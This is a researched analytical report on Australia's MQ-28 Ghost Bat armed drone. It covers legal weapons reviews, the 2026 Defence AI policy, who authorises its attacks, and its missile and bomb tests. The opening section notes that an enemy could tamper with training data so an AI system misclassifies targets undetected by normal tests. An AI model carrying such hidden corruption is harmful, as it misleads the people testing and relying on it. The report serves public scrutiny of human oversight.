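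AI is harder to test reliably than a bomb. Goussac and Liivoja point out that AI can perform worse when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy who tampered with that data could also make a system misclassify targets without normal tests revealing it. Legal scholar Lauren Sanders told a parliamentary hearing in 2024 that when a military nests several capabilities in its targeting process, each needs independent assurance. A person who approves a Ghost Bat's shot might rely on its sensors, the software that combines their readings and the display that shows the result, and Defence would miss faults in all of these if it tested only the missile.

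Companies often have the information that legal reviewers need but may be reluctant to share trade secrets. Australian Defence Magazine reports that Damian Copeland, who has conducted legal reviews for Defence for more than 15 years, wants Defence's buyers to require evidence of compliance with humanitarian law when companies submit their tenders. This seems sensible, since a company has the most reason to cooperate before it wins the contract. The proposal comes rather late for the Ghost Bat, however, because Boeing has already built and flown it.

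### Updates, new weapons and the Ghost Bat

Lawyers normally review a weapon at a particular time, but developers may update or retrain its software for as long as it is in service. Goussac and Liivoja ask when such a change makes a capability "new" enough for another review. A corrected map file probably wouldn't require one, but new software for recognising targets probably would. An update to route planning is harder to classify, because it could change the angle from which the aircraft sees a target and therefore how well it recognises it.

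An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, proposes that Defence publish a trigger for repeating the review of AI that helps people choose targets. It raises the question of whether updating, retraining or replacing the underlying model should always require a new review. The 2026 policy provides for reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle", although the article describes it as committing Defence to a review at acquisition. The policy's wording leaves officials to decide when a review is required, so a published trigger would still be useful.

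The case for another review is clearer when an aircraft gets a new type of weapon, as the Ghost Bat did when it went from air-to-air missiles to bombs. Legal advice about shooting down aircraft over the sea would be little help in reviewing the bombing of a vehicle on a road, where a bus could drive past while the bomb is falling.

Neither the 2026 policy nor the parliamentary inquiry's chapter on AI mentions the Ghost Bat, so they don't show whether Defence has reviewed it. Defence told the inquiry that it reviews weapons "prior to acquisition and operational use", so lawyers should finish a review before the RAAF puts the aircraft into service, which it plans to do in 2028. Some legal advice should arguably exist already, because the government has ordered aircraft, although many are for development and testing. Defence has no duty to announce a review or publish the result, so the lack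 of an announcement wouldn't be evidence that it had skipped one.

### Is Article 36 enough?

This secrecy was one of the main complaints in a parliamentary inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. A chapter of the inquiry's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, sets out the evidence and a subcommittee's conclusions.

Defence told the subcommittee that international law already regulates autonomous weapons. It said that a "system of controls", made up of layers of governance, policies and procedures, applies to all its technologies. It also promised to deploy only weapons it could use in accordance with Australia's legal obligations.

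The Australian Human Rights Commission called Article 36 reviews a critical safeguard, but said they rely on good faith. No mechanism compels a state to carry out a review, and a state that does so can keep the result to itself. The commission wanted an *informed* human in the loop, who would actively scrutinise the AI's recommendations, and a ban on lethal technology that cannot work this way.

The commission also argued that AI can't apply the proportionality rule because it doesn't understand the value of human life. This objection is strongest against a machine that weighs civilian harm itself. Under Australia's approach, people would weigh that harm beforehand, or keep the weapon out of places where they can't. The commission's complaint about secret reviews still matters, because outsiders can't check whether the people who set those limits knew enough to do so.

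Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the subcommittee that the existing rules can in principle deal with any new technology, although many may need fresh interpretation. If no individual had the intent needed for a criminal conviction, the state that chose to use the weapon would still be responsible. But the Law and Future of War Research Group, where Liivoja was research lead, called Defence's handling of AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked for more transparency about who was responsible for it.

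The subcommittee agreed with Defence and Liivoja that humanitarian law, and Article 36 in particular, is adequate to regulate autonomy and AI in weapons. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its obligations, and said Defence would need ways to test these systems before they entered service and to train people in their limitations. In 2015, a Senate committee had doubted that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons.

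The subcommittee's concluding comments don't address the commission's point about secrecy and enforcement. Even if the law covers the right subjects, as Liivoja argued, outsiders may have no way to find out whether Defence has followed it.

Goussac and Liivoja later suggested, as a partial remedy, that a state can keep the outcome of a review secret and still explain how and when it conducts reviews, and against which standards. Australia has done at least some of this. For example, the podcast Responsible Bytes links to an ADF guide to Article 36 reviews. Such a guide lets outsiders judge the procedure, but not how well lawyers applied it to a particular weapon.

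Goussac and Liivoja also call reviews "essential but insufficient". A review applies existing law, so it can't settle how much human involvement the law *should* require or which uses of AI governments should rule out. This doesn't contradict what Liivoja told Parliament, but it weakens Australia's case against new rules. Even if careful reviews keep Australia within existing law, governments would still have to agree on what they want the law to be.

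### Criticism of the 2026 policy

Parliament's inquiry came before the 2026 policy, which addressed one of the research group's concerns by requiring a named official for each AI capability. Several critics have since said the policy is not detailed enough.

An article in The Conversation described the policy as closer to a statement of intent. It found little in the policy about how the army, navy and air force would carry out the requirements, or about compliance, monitoring, funding and reporting. It found no detail on how Defence would test military AI. The article praised the requirement for legal reviews of AI in weapons as a meaningful commitment that few states have made.

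It compared the policy unfavourably with those of the United States and the United Kingdom. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public progress report by the UK Ministry of Defence, states that each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer to oversee responsible AI. Australia's policy assigns Accountable Officers to individual capabilities but includes no commitment to report publicly on whether the system is working.

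The Cove's article describes a scenario in which an AI system supplied by a partner country recommends a target in the middle of the night, and an Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide. The commander doesn't know whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The article suggests that units could require an operator to read out the AI's confidence score and the source of its data before the commander authorises a strike, and require a second person to approve riskier strikes. The policy leaves out details of this kind. They would also matter for a Ghost Bat operator, who might have much less than ninety seconds.

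*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that Defence's spending on AI has outpaced its rules, and recommends points at which an AI-assisted decision must stop for human review. However, it wrongly describes Article 36 as a legal requirement for informed human judgement in targeting, when Article 36 requires a state to review its weapons. The error is important because it could lead readers to think Australia has already accepted a treaty duty to keep a person in the loop.

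A policy brief by Turillazzi in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* recommends that Australia publish a short set of principles, including what it will not automate. This would address the main omission in the policy's list of control models. For instance, Defence could announce that machine-machine teaming may be used to search for targets but never to attack them.

Another critic worries the policy will be too restrictive. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* questions how officials can meet the traceability and accountability duties when a system learns in the field. Electronic warfare (EW) includes jamming enemy radars, and a jammer that adapts to an unfamiliar signal could be very useful. The Ghost Bat can carry EW equipment in its nose, but if the software changes during a mission, it may no longer behave like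 the version that testers and lawyers assessed.

The policy partly addresses the complaints about detail. Defence plans to update the settings as technology changes, and has assigned its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre to develop ways to monitor compliance. According to The Cove, Defence is still reviewing the doctrine that would turn the principles into standards for commanders. The policy gives no firm date, and the first Ghost Bats could enter service in just over a year.

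## How the RAAF and Boeing describe command of the aircraft

The 2026 policy lets Defence choose how people control the Ghost Bat, and the public knows about that choice mainly from statements by officials and executives. On 19 November 2025 Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the RAAF's Head of Air Force Capability, described the aircraft to a parliamentary subcommittee as "semi-autonomous" and said "we always have a person in control of it", at a ground station or in another aircraft. His evidence appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, a chapter from the inquiry into Defence's 2023–24 annual report.

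Hogan gave surveillance as his example of a job for the aircraft, or "just looking over the fence and seeing what's happening", 19 days before a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone.

Boeing prefers the word "autonomous". Boeing (2025) announced the missile test on 9 December as an "air-to-air autonomous weapon engagement", although according to the same press release a person on another aircraft authorised it. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) carries the company's statement on the bomb test a year later. In it, Amy List, managing director of Boeing Defence Australia, called the aircraft a "flexible autonomous combat system", while Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's research division, spoke of "keeping humans firmly in control".

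Hogan and Boeing are probably describing the same arrangement, in which the aircraft flies itself and a person approves the attack. But Hogan was answering to Parliament, while Boeing is trying to sell the aircraft. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) presents test flights in California as a demonstration of "export potential".

Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, called the Ghost Bat "more than a drone" and "an autonomous aerial vehicle" in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025). He reasoned that an operator typically pilots a drone constantly. At the same event, he listed the aircraft among the first five products that a new government sales office would promote abroad.

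"Control" is an even vaguer word than "autonomous". In these statements it could mean any of the following:

- *Tasking.* A person gives the aircraft a job and leaves it to work out how to do it.

- *Supervision.* A person is on the loop and can redirect or stop the aircraft.

- *Approval.* A person is in the loop and has to agree to each shot.

Hogan's assurance that someone is always in control would be true under any of these meanings, so it doesn't show that a person must approve each shot.

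### Who commands the aircraft

Boeing and the RAAF call the person in charge of a Ghost Bat its "custodian". Boeing says that in the missile test, an operator on an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took custodianship once the Ghost Bat was airborne, "ensuring safety and engagement oversight". Someone else presumably had custody during take-off, so the person who launches a Ghost Bat need not be the one in charge when it attacks.

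Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the Chief of Air Force, gave the most precise official account the day after the shot, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). He said the custodian on the E-7A "provided the command authorities" for the Ghost Bat to "deploy, engage and fire". An F/A-18F Super Hornet was flying with the Ghost Bat and passed the target to the E-7A, but the Super Hornet's crew did not give the order. This is slightly surprising, because Conroy said at the same event that the Ghost Bat "turns a single fighter into a combat team".

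Officials had been less precise about an earlier trial, but the accounts of it all sound like tasking. Boeing (2025) announced on 16 June that one E-7A operator "took control" of two Ghost Bats in flight and a third, digital one. The operator told the aircraft to protect the E-7A, according to the defence news site Sandboxx. Conroy later described the operator as controlling both aircraft and "sending it on their missions".

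Tasking will probably become more common as the fleet grows. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. One person could hardly steer three jets, but could still approve each shot individually if the requests didn't all come at the same time.

The custodian may also be far from the aircraft. When Boeing (2026) presented its new long-range communications link in June, it said the custodian could work from a crewed aircraft, a ground station or a ship "at unlimited standoff distances". Boeing was advertising an option to several air forces, so this doesn't show where the RAAF would put its custodians.

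The person commanding an Australian Ghost Bat might not be Australian. Trevithick reports in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* that the US Air Force's top officer in the Pacific described the service as "threaded in tight" with Australia's work on the aircraft. Chappell had said at Woomera that the Ghost Bat would be interchangeable with aircraft that close allies fly. If an American pilot approved a shot from an Australian Ghost Bat, the two countries would need to have agreed in advance whose rules of engagement applied. Chappell did not discuss this.

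### What the aircraft decides for itself

Most of the decisions Boeing attributes to the aircraft are about movement. In the missile test it "adjusted its position" before it received authorisation, and in the bomb test it flew itself to a release position.

FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that the missile shot needed only four human commands. The aircraft needs impressively little steering, but the number of commands is a poor measure of human control, which depends on what each command leaves to the machine.

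Neither Boeing nor the RAAF claimed that the Ghost Bat chose its own target in these tests. Boeing said that the Super Hornet identified and tracked the target drone, and that all three aircraft then shared the data. In its account of the bomb test, Boeing referred to a "designated ground target" but did not say who designated it.

Future versions could divide the work differently. Boeing said in June 2026 that open software standards let operators tailor the aircraft's weapons, command and control, and "mission autonomy". That tailoring wouldn't necessarily let the aircraft fire without approval. Still, Miller's assurance about human control depends partly on how customers set up the aircraft, which Boeing can't guarantee for all of them.

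Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, gives a hypothetical example of how a mission commander and Ghost Bats might divide the work in combat. Visser belongs to the Australian Defence Force (ADF), but the views are the author's own. In the example, F-35A fighters and Ghost Bats are on a mission to suppress enemy air defences when a new threat appears. The Ghost Bats use their sensors to search for and classify objects, then recommend a change of formation. The mission commander, in an F-35A, lets them make small manoeuvres but keeps authority over lethal effects.

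This division seems sensible, but a commander with full authority could still approve the wrong attack if the software had mislabelled a civilian radar as part of a missile battery.

### Who can approve a shot

Boeing and the RAAF describe command of the aircraft most clearly in their accounts of the two weapons tests. The E-7A custodian authorised the missile shot, and a Boeing operator at a ground station authorised the bomb release. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* notes that official accounts of the missile test consistently describe the E-7A crew as clearing the engagement and supervising the Ghost Bat throughout.

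It is reasonable for a company employee to approve a bomb release on a test range, especially since the bomb was inert. In combat, the RAAF would presumably want one of its own people to approve the release.

Other official accounts do not mention who approved the missile shot. The Australian Government left this out when it announced new funding on 9 December 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) also left it out of an article three days later, although the article did mention the sergeant who helped load the missile.

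Newdick and Rogoway interpret the bomb test as showing Boeing's general approach, in which a human "retains authority over the weapons release". That is a fair description of the tests so far, but no minister, RAAF officer or Boeing executive promised in these statements that a person would approve every shot once the aircraft was in service.

ADF authors don't use consistent terms for the human role either. A week after the missile test, the RAAF's Air and Space Power Centre published *Beyond the buzzwords* (Joyce 2025), a short paper on the route from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous combat aircraft. Joyce asks the air force to be stricter with its language, and defines an automated system as one that follows a script and an autonomous system as one that works out for itself how to reach a goal in a complex environment. Joyce agrees with Hogan that the Ghost Bat is semi-autonomous, and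 by this standard Boeing exaggerates when it calls the aircraft "autonomous".

Joyce also calls the Ghost Bat a "human-on-the-loop" system, which would normally mean it can attack without approval. But Joyce adds that the aircraft can't yet "make lethal decisions independently", which would mean a person has to make them. The two statements are compatible only if "on the loop" refers to a commander who supervises how the aircraft flies and uses its sensors.

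Visser, writing four months later, argues for a human in the loop as the "ultimate decision-maker", in line with doctrine. This sounds stricter than Joyce's version, but Visser concludes that a human ultimately "pilots autonomous lethal machines either through programming or direct input". If programming counts, the human in the loop could be someone who set the aircraft's limits weeks before the attack. That is very close to the system of control, and most people wouldn't take "human in the loop" to mean that.

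Joyce treats full autonomy as the end point of development. At Level 5 on the paper's scale, an aircraft would determine its own flight path, select targets and engage them without human intervention. Joyce expects this to be a challenge for the 2040s because software, trust, regulation and costs must all improve first. To support the forecast, Joyce compares autonomous aircraft to driverless cars, which took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to Waymo taxis in Arizona in 2020.

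That comparison is a weak guide to when the RAAF could stop requiring human approval to fire. An aircraft that already flies to a firing position and waits for permission might need far less than 20 years of work before it could fire without permission. Doing so lawfully in airspace shared with airliners is much harder.

Joyce also considers the lack of "clear, internationally agreed frameworks" a significant barrier to deploying fully autonomous weapons. Australia's diplomats argued at the UN that existing law is enough, so Joyce, an ADF author, apparently sees a gap that they did not.

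Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads a division that covers space, intelligence and cyber, spoke about command more broadly in a 2026 podcast discussion of AI. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas summarises their position that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions and commanders keep the final say. They were mainly describing AI that sorts information and ranks options for a commander. For an armed aircraft, "final say" is as open to interpretation as the 2026 policy's reference to human judgement.

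### What happens if the link fails

None of these officials or executives said what an armed Ghost Bat would do if it lost contact with its custodian, or whether the RAAF would ever let it attack without approval. If it lost contact, the aircraft might fly home, circle until the link returned, or continue with its last order, which could include an attack the custodian had already approved. Reporters at the two press conferences asked about exports, production and Chinese drones, but not about either issue.

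Security concerns could explain some of the silence. If an enemy knew that a Ghost Bat turned for home whenever it lost its communications link, they could easily defeat it by jamming the link. But Defence could presumably say whether a person must approve every attack without revealing how the aircraft responds to jamming.

Visser discusses a strike under degraded communications, but with crewed aircraft. Two F-35A pilots lose most contact with headquarters, weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and decide to continue. They then launch cruise missiles that refine their own approach to the target. A Ghost Bat that lost its link would have no pilot on board to decide whether to continue the attack.

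Visser recommends that the RAAF practise fighting with degraded communications and practise delegating decisions, including in ethical and legal grey areas. The paper describes a form of autonomy in which a process follows set rules "in the absence of input". This would be one way to keep a Ghost Bat useful when jamming cuts it off from its custodian, though Visser does not apply it to that case.

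### From surveillance to an armed aircraft

The government did not always present the Ghost Bat as a weapon. According to Kadidal's *Australia keeps options open on Ghost Bat*, the government first said the aircraft would provide both strike and intelligence support. Then, during the Albanese government's first term, Australian media reported that it was considering the aircraft mainly for unarmed reconnaissance. Matt Thistlethwaite, then Assistant Minister for Defence, called the aircraft an important part of the "reconnaissance and surveillance programme". He acknowledged that it could carry weapons in the future and said the government would decide later.

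In early 2024 Conroy announced A$400 million for the programme, which took total federal spending on it to A$1 billion. At the Avalon airshow in 2025, Hogan still described the programme as focused on sensors and on how uncrewed aircraft would fit into the RAAF. The head of Boeing's defence business, however, wanted to fire an air-to-air weapon within 12 months, FlightGlobal reported.

By September 2025 the minister, Conroy, agreed with Boeing. He said at Woomera that a missile firing would come next, because the government intended the aircraft to "detect, track and destroy enemy combatants". The government had not yet decided whether to order more of the aircraft. It announced that it would on 9 December, the day after the missile test, and said the money would turn the Ghost Bat into a "fully operational war fighting asset".

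Conroy told reporters in Sydney that all Ghost Bats would have the option to carry weapons, so that an adversary who saw one couldn't tell whether it was there for surveillance or combat. Not every aircraft will be armed on every flight.

The range of possible weapons has since grown. In February 2026 Conroy said the government was looking at fitting British weapons (Kadidal, *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat*), and the bomb test followed later in the year. Publicly, ministers explained the change by citing deterrence, Australian jobs and the protection of aircrew, but they said much less about whether a more heavily armed aircraft would need different rules for approving an attack.

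### What the parliamentary inquiry recommended

The inquiry that heard Hogan's evidence might have asked for such rules. Hogan described the Ghost Bat as semi-autonomous, which fits neither of the definitions in the inquiry's chapter. The chapter defines uncrewed systems as fully human-controlled and autonomous systems as able to operate without human intervention.

Defence told the subcommittee that it would use AI responsibly and in line with international law. RAND Australia, a research organisation, reported that the ADF had revised its guide to legal reviews of weapons. The new version adds a "functional review" for technologies such as autonomous systems and AI, which could improve reviews of the Ghost Bat's software. RAND also called the lack of effective international regulation a "significant hurdle".

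The Australian Strategic Policy Institute asked for a dedicated Defence policy on autonomous systems and AI, and the March 2026 policy met at least part of that request. Mick Ryan, a retired major general, thought Australia was already a long way towards such rules. He argued that armies have spent 5,000 years learning to trust and oversee subordinates, and now need to adapt those methods to machines. His argument resembles the system of control and has the same difficulty, which is that a machine, unlike a human subordinate, may not detect when it needs to ask what an order means.

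The committee was satisfied that the ADF was complying with international and domestic requirements. But it admitted that it had received "limited evidence" about how Defence ensures compliance with international policy, which gives little support to that conclusion.

Two of its three recommendations on uncrewed systems are about buying small, cheap drones and helping industry produce them quickly. The other is that the government should ensure the rules for Defence's use of autonomous systems are "fit for purpose" and have due regard for humanitarian law. That recommendation doesn't mention weapons release, so the government could accept it in full without deciding whether a person must approve each shot.

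## What the flight tests show

A person approved the attack in both of the Ghost Bat's announced weapons tests. The RAAF had worked up to the first test over more than a year, starting with orders to climb and descend and moving on to whole missions. Nearly everything the public knows about these flights comes from Boeing, Defence and the US military, who choose what to release.

### From flight commands to missions

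The first RAAF member to command a Ghost Bat was Wing Commander Phil Parsons, who had spent a decade piloting other remotely operated aircraft. *RAAF takes control of Ghost Bat for first time* (Kuper, August 2024) reported that Parsons ordered the aircraft to climb, descend, accelerate and decelerate. Before him, only Boeing's pilots had taken part in the testing. These commands are similar to those an airline pilot enters into an autopilot. The aircraft works out how to move its control surfaces, and the person decides nearly everything else.

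Parsons had trained as a launch and recovery operator, who oversees ground preparation, take-off and landing. Glen Ferguson, Boeing's director for the MQ-28, told Kuper's publication that this operator takes the aircraft back at the end of the mission, so the operator and the custodian need a reliable way to hand over control in both directions. It would be serious if both of them, or neither, believed they had control of an armed aircraft.

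By mid-2025 the orders were much broader. In an E-7A trial at Woomera that Boeing announced in June, one operator sent two real Ghost Bats and a digital one on a mission against an airborne target.

The aircraft probably did not shoot anything down on the mission with the Wedgetail. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* quotes Defence as saying only that they flew "a mission against an airborne target", which is a weaker claim than the headline. The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) describes the target in that earlier mission as simulated. Boeing did not say what the operator ordered the aircraft to do, or whether the mission included a rehearsal of permission to fire.

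Boeing's Australian arm developed the trial's software with Defence's scientists and the US Air Force's research laboratories. Ferguson called the trial a first step towards building partners' software directly into the E-7A. That suggests the operator was using software added for the trial, so the display an RAAF custodian eventually uses to approve a shot may look quite different.

### What the RAAF asked Boeing to demonstrate

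The E-7A trial belonged to Capability Demonstration 2025, a series of missions that ran from April to June. The RAAF defined them. Boeing (2025) announced in September that it had finished four months early, and that the missions had validated five things:

- *Autonomous behaviours and mission execution.* The aircraft carried out missions without a person steering it throughout.

- *Multi-ship operations.* Several Ghost Bats flew together, to add numbers to a formation.

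- *Deployment.* Crews operated the aircraft from RAAF Base Tindal in the Northern Territory. Shephard Media's *Ghost Bat drone makes first deployment in latest milestone* (2025) describes this as its first flight outside the Woomera area.

- *Teaming with an E-7A.* One operator controlled more than one Ghost Bat.

- *Data fusion.* The Ghost Bats combined data among themselves and sent the result to a crewed aircraft.

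In *Boeing completes MQ-28 capability demonstrations*, Kadidal calls these operational requirements, but Boeing's announcement gives no criteria for passing any of them. Two aircraft might satisfy "multi-ship operations" by flying a planned pattern without colliding, or they might have to react together to something unexpected. Reacting together would be much better evidence of how they would behave in combat.

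None of the five is about weapons or how a person approves an attack. The fifth still matters for control, because a custodian who relies on fused data sees one combined picture and may not know which aircraft a mistake came from.

Air forces often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing where the object is, and "target" means deciding what to do about it and with which weapon. According to Ferguson, Boeing had proved the first four steps for the MQ-28, as the RAAF had asked. But Boeing also says the aircraft is designed to "complement" these steps, so it is unclear how much of each step it performs itself. For example, a Ghost Bat could help find a target by forwarding a radar contact to an E-7A, while the people on the E-7A do all the identifying.

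By then the programme had about 150 hours of flying and more than 20,000 hours of virtual testing. Relying heavily on simulation is sensible because engineers can repeat a mission thousands of times without endangering anyone, but simulated sensors produce only the errors that programmers thought to include.

### The missile shot

The first weapons test took place at Woomera on 8 December 2025, during a trial called Kareela 25-4 that ran from 17 November to 12 December. The Ghost Bat carried a radar-guided AIM-120 missile on an external pylon. The target was a Phoenix, a jet-powered drone that the contractor Qinetiq operates.

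Parsons, by then in charge of the RAAF detachment, told the Australian Department of Defence that the team went from the idea for the shot to firing it in nine months. The preparation included new ways of working on the ground. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile, was used to doing the checks with a pilot in the cockpit, but the MQ-28 has no pilot or cockpit.

TWZ's *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales* lists the four commands that the aircraft received, based on details Boeing gave at the Singapore Airshow. Together with Boeing's announcement, the list makes it possible to reconstruct most of the engagement:

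1. *Take-off.* The Ghost Bat, the E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet left from separate locations. The first command told the Ghost Bat to take off. An operator on the E-7A took custody of it once it was airborne.

2. *Patrol.* The second command told it to set up an orbit on a defensive patrol. The aircraft flew the orbit by itself.

3. *Detection.* The Super Hornet, which was flying in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified and tracked the target drone.

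4. *Sharing the track.* All three aircraft then shared the targeting data, so the E-7A operator and the Ghost Bat had the same target.

5. *Intercept.* The third command told the Ghost Bat to leave its patrol and intercept the target. It worked out its own approach and adjusted its position.

6. *Authorisation.* The E-7A authorised the attack. The fourth command told the Ghost Bat to arm its weapon and release the missile once it was within firing parameters.

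7. *Release.* The Ghost Bat met those parameters and released the missile, which dropped clear before its motor ignited. Boeing and the Australian Government both say that the target was destroyed.

The order of the middle steps is partly inferred. The fourth command and the E-7A's authorisation were probably the same message, but this is unclear.

The E-7A operator took over the Ghost Bat after take-off, so somebody else presumably gave the first of its four commands, most likely a launch and recovery operator on the ground. Some reports credit all four to the E-7A. Vasile's *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat*, for example, describes the E-7A's crew as controlling the Ghost Bat, which received only four commands.

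The fourth command was conditional. A person decided that the Ghost Bat could attack this drone, and the aircraft then determined when the conditions for firing were right. Boeing did not list those conditions, but they probably included range, speed and angle. On this account, nobody on the E-7A pressed a button when the weapon was released.

A fighter pilot cleared to engage also chooses when to fire, but can hold fire if the contact turns out to look like an airliner. Boeing did not say whether the Ghost Bat would have detected anything like that, or whether its firing parameters covered anything except the geometry of the shot.

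The time between authorisation and release therefore matters, but neither Boeing nor Defence gave it. At Mach 0.9 the Ghost Bat covers roughly 16 km a minute, and the gap between it and an approaching target could close at twice that rate. Authorisation given five seconds before release would be close to a human decision to fire. If the operator gave it three minutes before, the situation could change, and control would depend on whether the operator could still cancel the authorisation.

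Boeing and Defence also did not say which aircraft guided the missile after launch. An AIM-120 fired at a distant target normally receives updates in flight, then switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight.

Reports conflict on which version of the Ghost Bat fired. TWZ calls it a Block 2, but FlightGlobal's *Boeing plans for rate production of operational MQ-28s within two years* later reported that the first Block 2 was only then entering ground tests, so the aircraft was probably a Block 1.

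### How much did the crewed aircraft do?

The Turkish defence site TurDef rejected Boeing's description of the shot as an "autonomous weapon engagement". TurDef's *Boeing Australia’s MQ-28 Test Raises Key Autonomy Questions* describes the announcement as closer to public relations than to a validated milestone. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Boeing has never confirmed that a test Ghost Bat has a working air-to-air radar, and no radar antenna appears in public photographs.

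2. Without one, the aircraft could not have found the target itself, so the data may well have come from the E-7A.

3. An aircraft that follows an engagement profile based on another aircraft's data isn't making its own judgements, so the engagement was not autonomous.

4. The video doesn't show the missile hitting the target, so viewers have to infer that it did.

TurDef adds that the E-7A, a large aircraft based on the Boeing 737, has no stealth and has to stay well away from enemy fighters. If the Ghost Bat needs to remain within the E-7A's radar coverage, this could draw a valuable crew closer to danger, when the Ghost Bat is meant to keep crews out of it.

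The fourth point is the weakest. The Aviationist also noticed that the video shows no impact, but Boeing, two ministers and the Chief of Air Force all said that the missile destroyed the drone, and several American organisations took part in the trial. It seems unlikely that they would all support a false claim. TurDef also doubted that the aircraft had released a weapon, although Defence published a photograph of the launch.

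The first two points are much better supported. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that no infrared search and track sensor is visible in the trial photographs, though some Ghost Bats carry one in the nose to detect the heat of other aircraft. The aircraft in the trial did have a radome, a nose cover that lets radar signals through, so it may have had a radar. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the Ghost Bat could have identified and tracked the target on its own.

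TurDef seems to have been wrong about where the data came from. Boeing credits the Super Hornet with finding the target, which also weakens the point about radar coverage, since the E-7A reportedly contributed mainly custody and authorisation. Either way, a crewed aircraft found the target, so the test still doesn't support the claim of autonomy in finding one. The Aviationist similarly concluded that the Ghost Bat had acted as an "off-board weapons release platform".

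The third point depends on the kind of autonomy. The Ghost Bat flew itself, held a patrol, planned an intercept and fired when it reached the right position. That shows considerable autonomy in flying and carrying out a mission, but the test gave no evidence of autonomy in choosing what to attack. TurDef is right to object to Boeing's phrase because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

TurDef's standard for a mature aircraft includes the ability to decide independently whether to engage, within rules of engagement. Someone who wants people to control attacks would welcome the MQ-28's lack of this ability. In December, a Super Hornet crew identified the target and a custodian on another aircraft authorised the shot, so at least two sets of people could have noticed a mistake.

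A Super Hornet did the finding, fixing and tracking in the test, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the Ghost Bat can tell one aircraft from another. This also makes Boeing's announcement of September 2025, three months earlier, harder to interpret, because Boeing had said that the programme had proved the find, fix, track and target steps. There may be a simple reason for using the Super Hornet, such as range safety, or the RAAF may have wanted to practise the teamwork.

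### Valiant Shield

The Ghost Bat next appeared in a large US-led exercise, Valiant Shield, operating from Rota, an island north of Guam, from 21 June to 1 July 2026. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield* (2026) had announced beforehand that such aircraft would fly defensive counter-air missions, which protect friendly forces from enemy aircraft, and offensive ones, which attack the enemy's aircraft and air defences.

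The same announcement commits the US Air Force to keeping a human in the loop "for all critical decisions", a stronger promise than any Australian officials have made about the tests. It doesn't define a critical decision. Firing a missile must be one, and telling the aircraft to switch on a sensor probably isn't, but choosing which of six contacts to report first might or might not be.

It wasn't clear who would make those decisions. D'Urso (2026) noted in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* that either fighter crews or operators elsewhere might control the aircraft. Tran (2026) mentioned a ground control unit on Rota, and the operators who used it to plan, in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*. That doesn't rule out a pilot taking over in flight, as the E-7A operator did at Woomera.

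Tran's account is mostly about power, fuel and communications, because the American unit in charge wanted to learn how to deploy and sustain such aircraft at a remote base. The Aviationist's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) shows that on 28 June, US airmen and RAAF members tried out ways to refuel and rearm the Ghost Bat with an HC-130J transport. If a ground control unit's generator runs out of fuel, the unit stops working and the people in it lose control of the aircraft, unless someone else can take over.

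Boeing's statement after the exercise, in Joint Forces News' *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026), lists eight types of aircraft that took part alongside the Ghost Bat. One was the EA-18G, a jamming aircraft, but Boeing didn't say that anyone jammed the Ghost Bat. Neither Boeing nor Tran reports how often operators had to intervene, how many simulated attacks the aircraft made or whether it lost its link. The exercise is good evidence that a crew can run the aircraft from a small island, but it adds very little evidence about control of an attack.

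### The bomb release

The second weapons test took place at the US Navy's Point Mugu Sea Range in California, but Boeing's announcement of the test gave no date. In May, Boeing had announced three flights from Point Mugu without mentioning a bomb, and its December statement again referred to three flights there. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*, therefore considers the date unclear. The file name of Boeing's photograph of the release contains the digits 110426, which would mean 11 April 2026 in the Australian date format and 4 November 2026 in the American one.

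The weapon was a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb that glides to coordinates loaded before release. Newdick and Rogoway identified the bomb in Boeing's video as inert, meaning it had no live warhead. A crewed Super Hornet accompanied the Ghost Bat out of Point Mugu as a safety aircraft.

The sequence was simpler than at Woomera. According to Boeing's account in Australian Defence Magazine, the Ghost Bat flew itself to a position where it could release the bomb at long range with less exposure to simulated threats, and a Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the attack.

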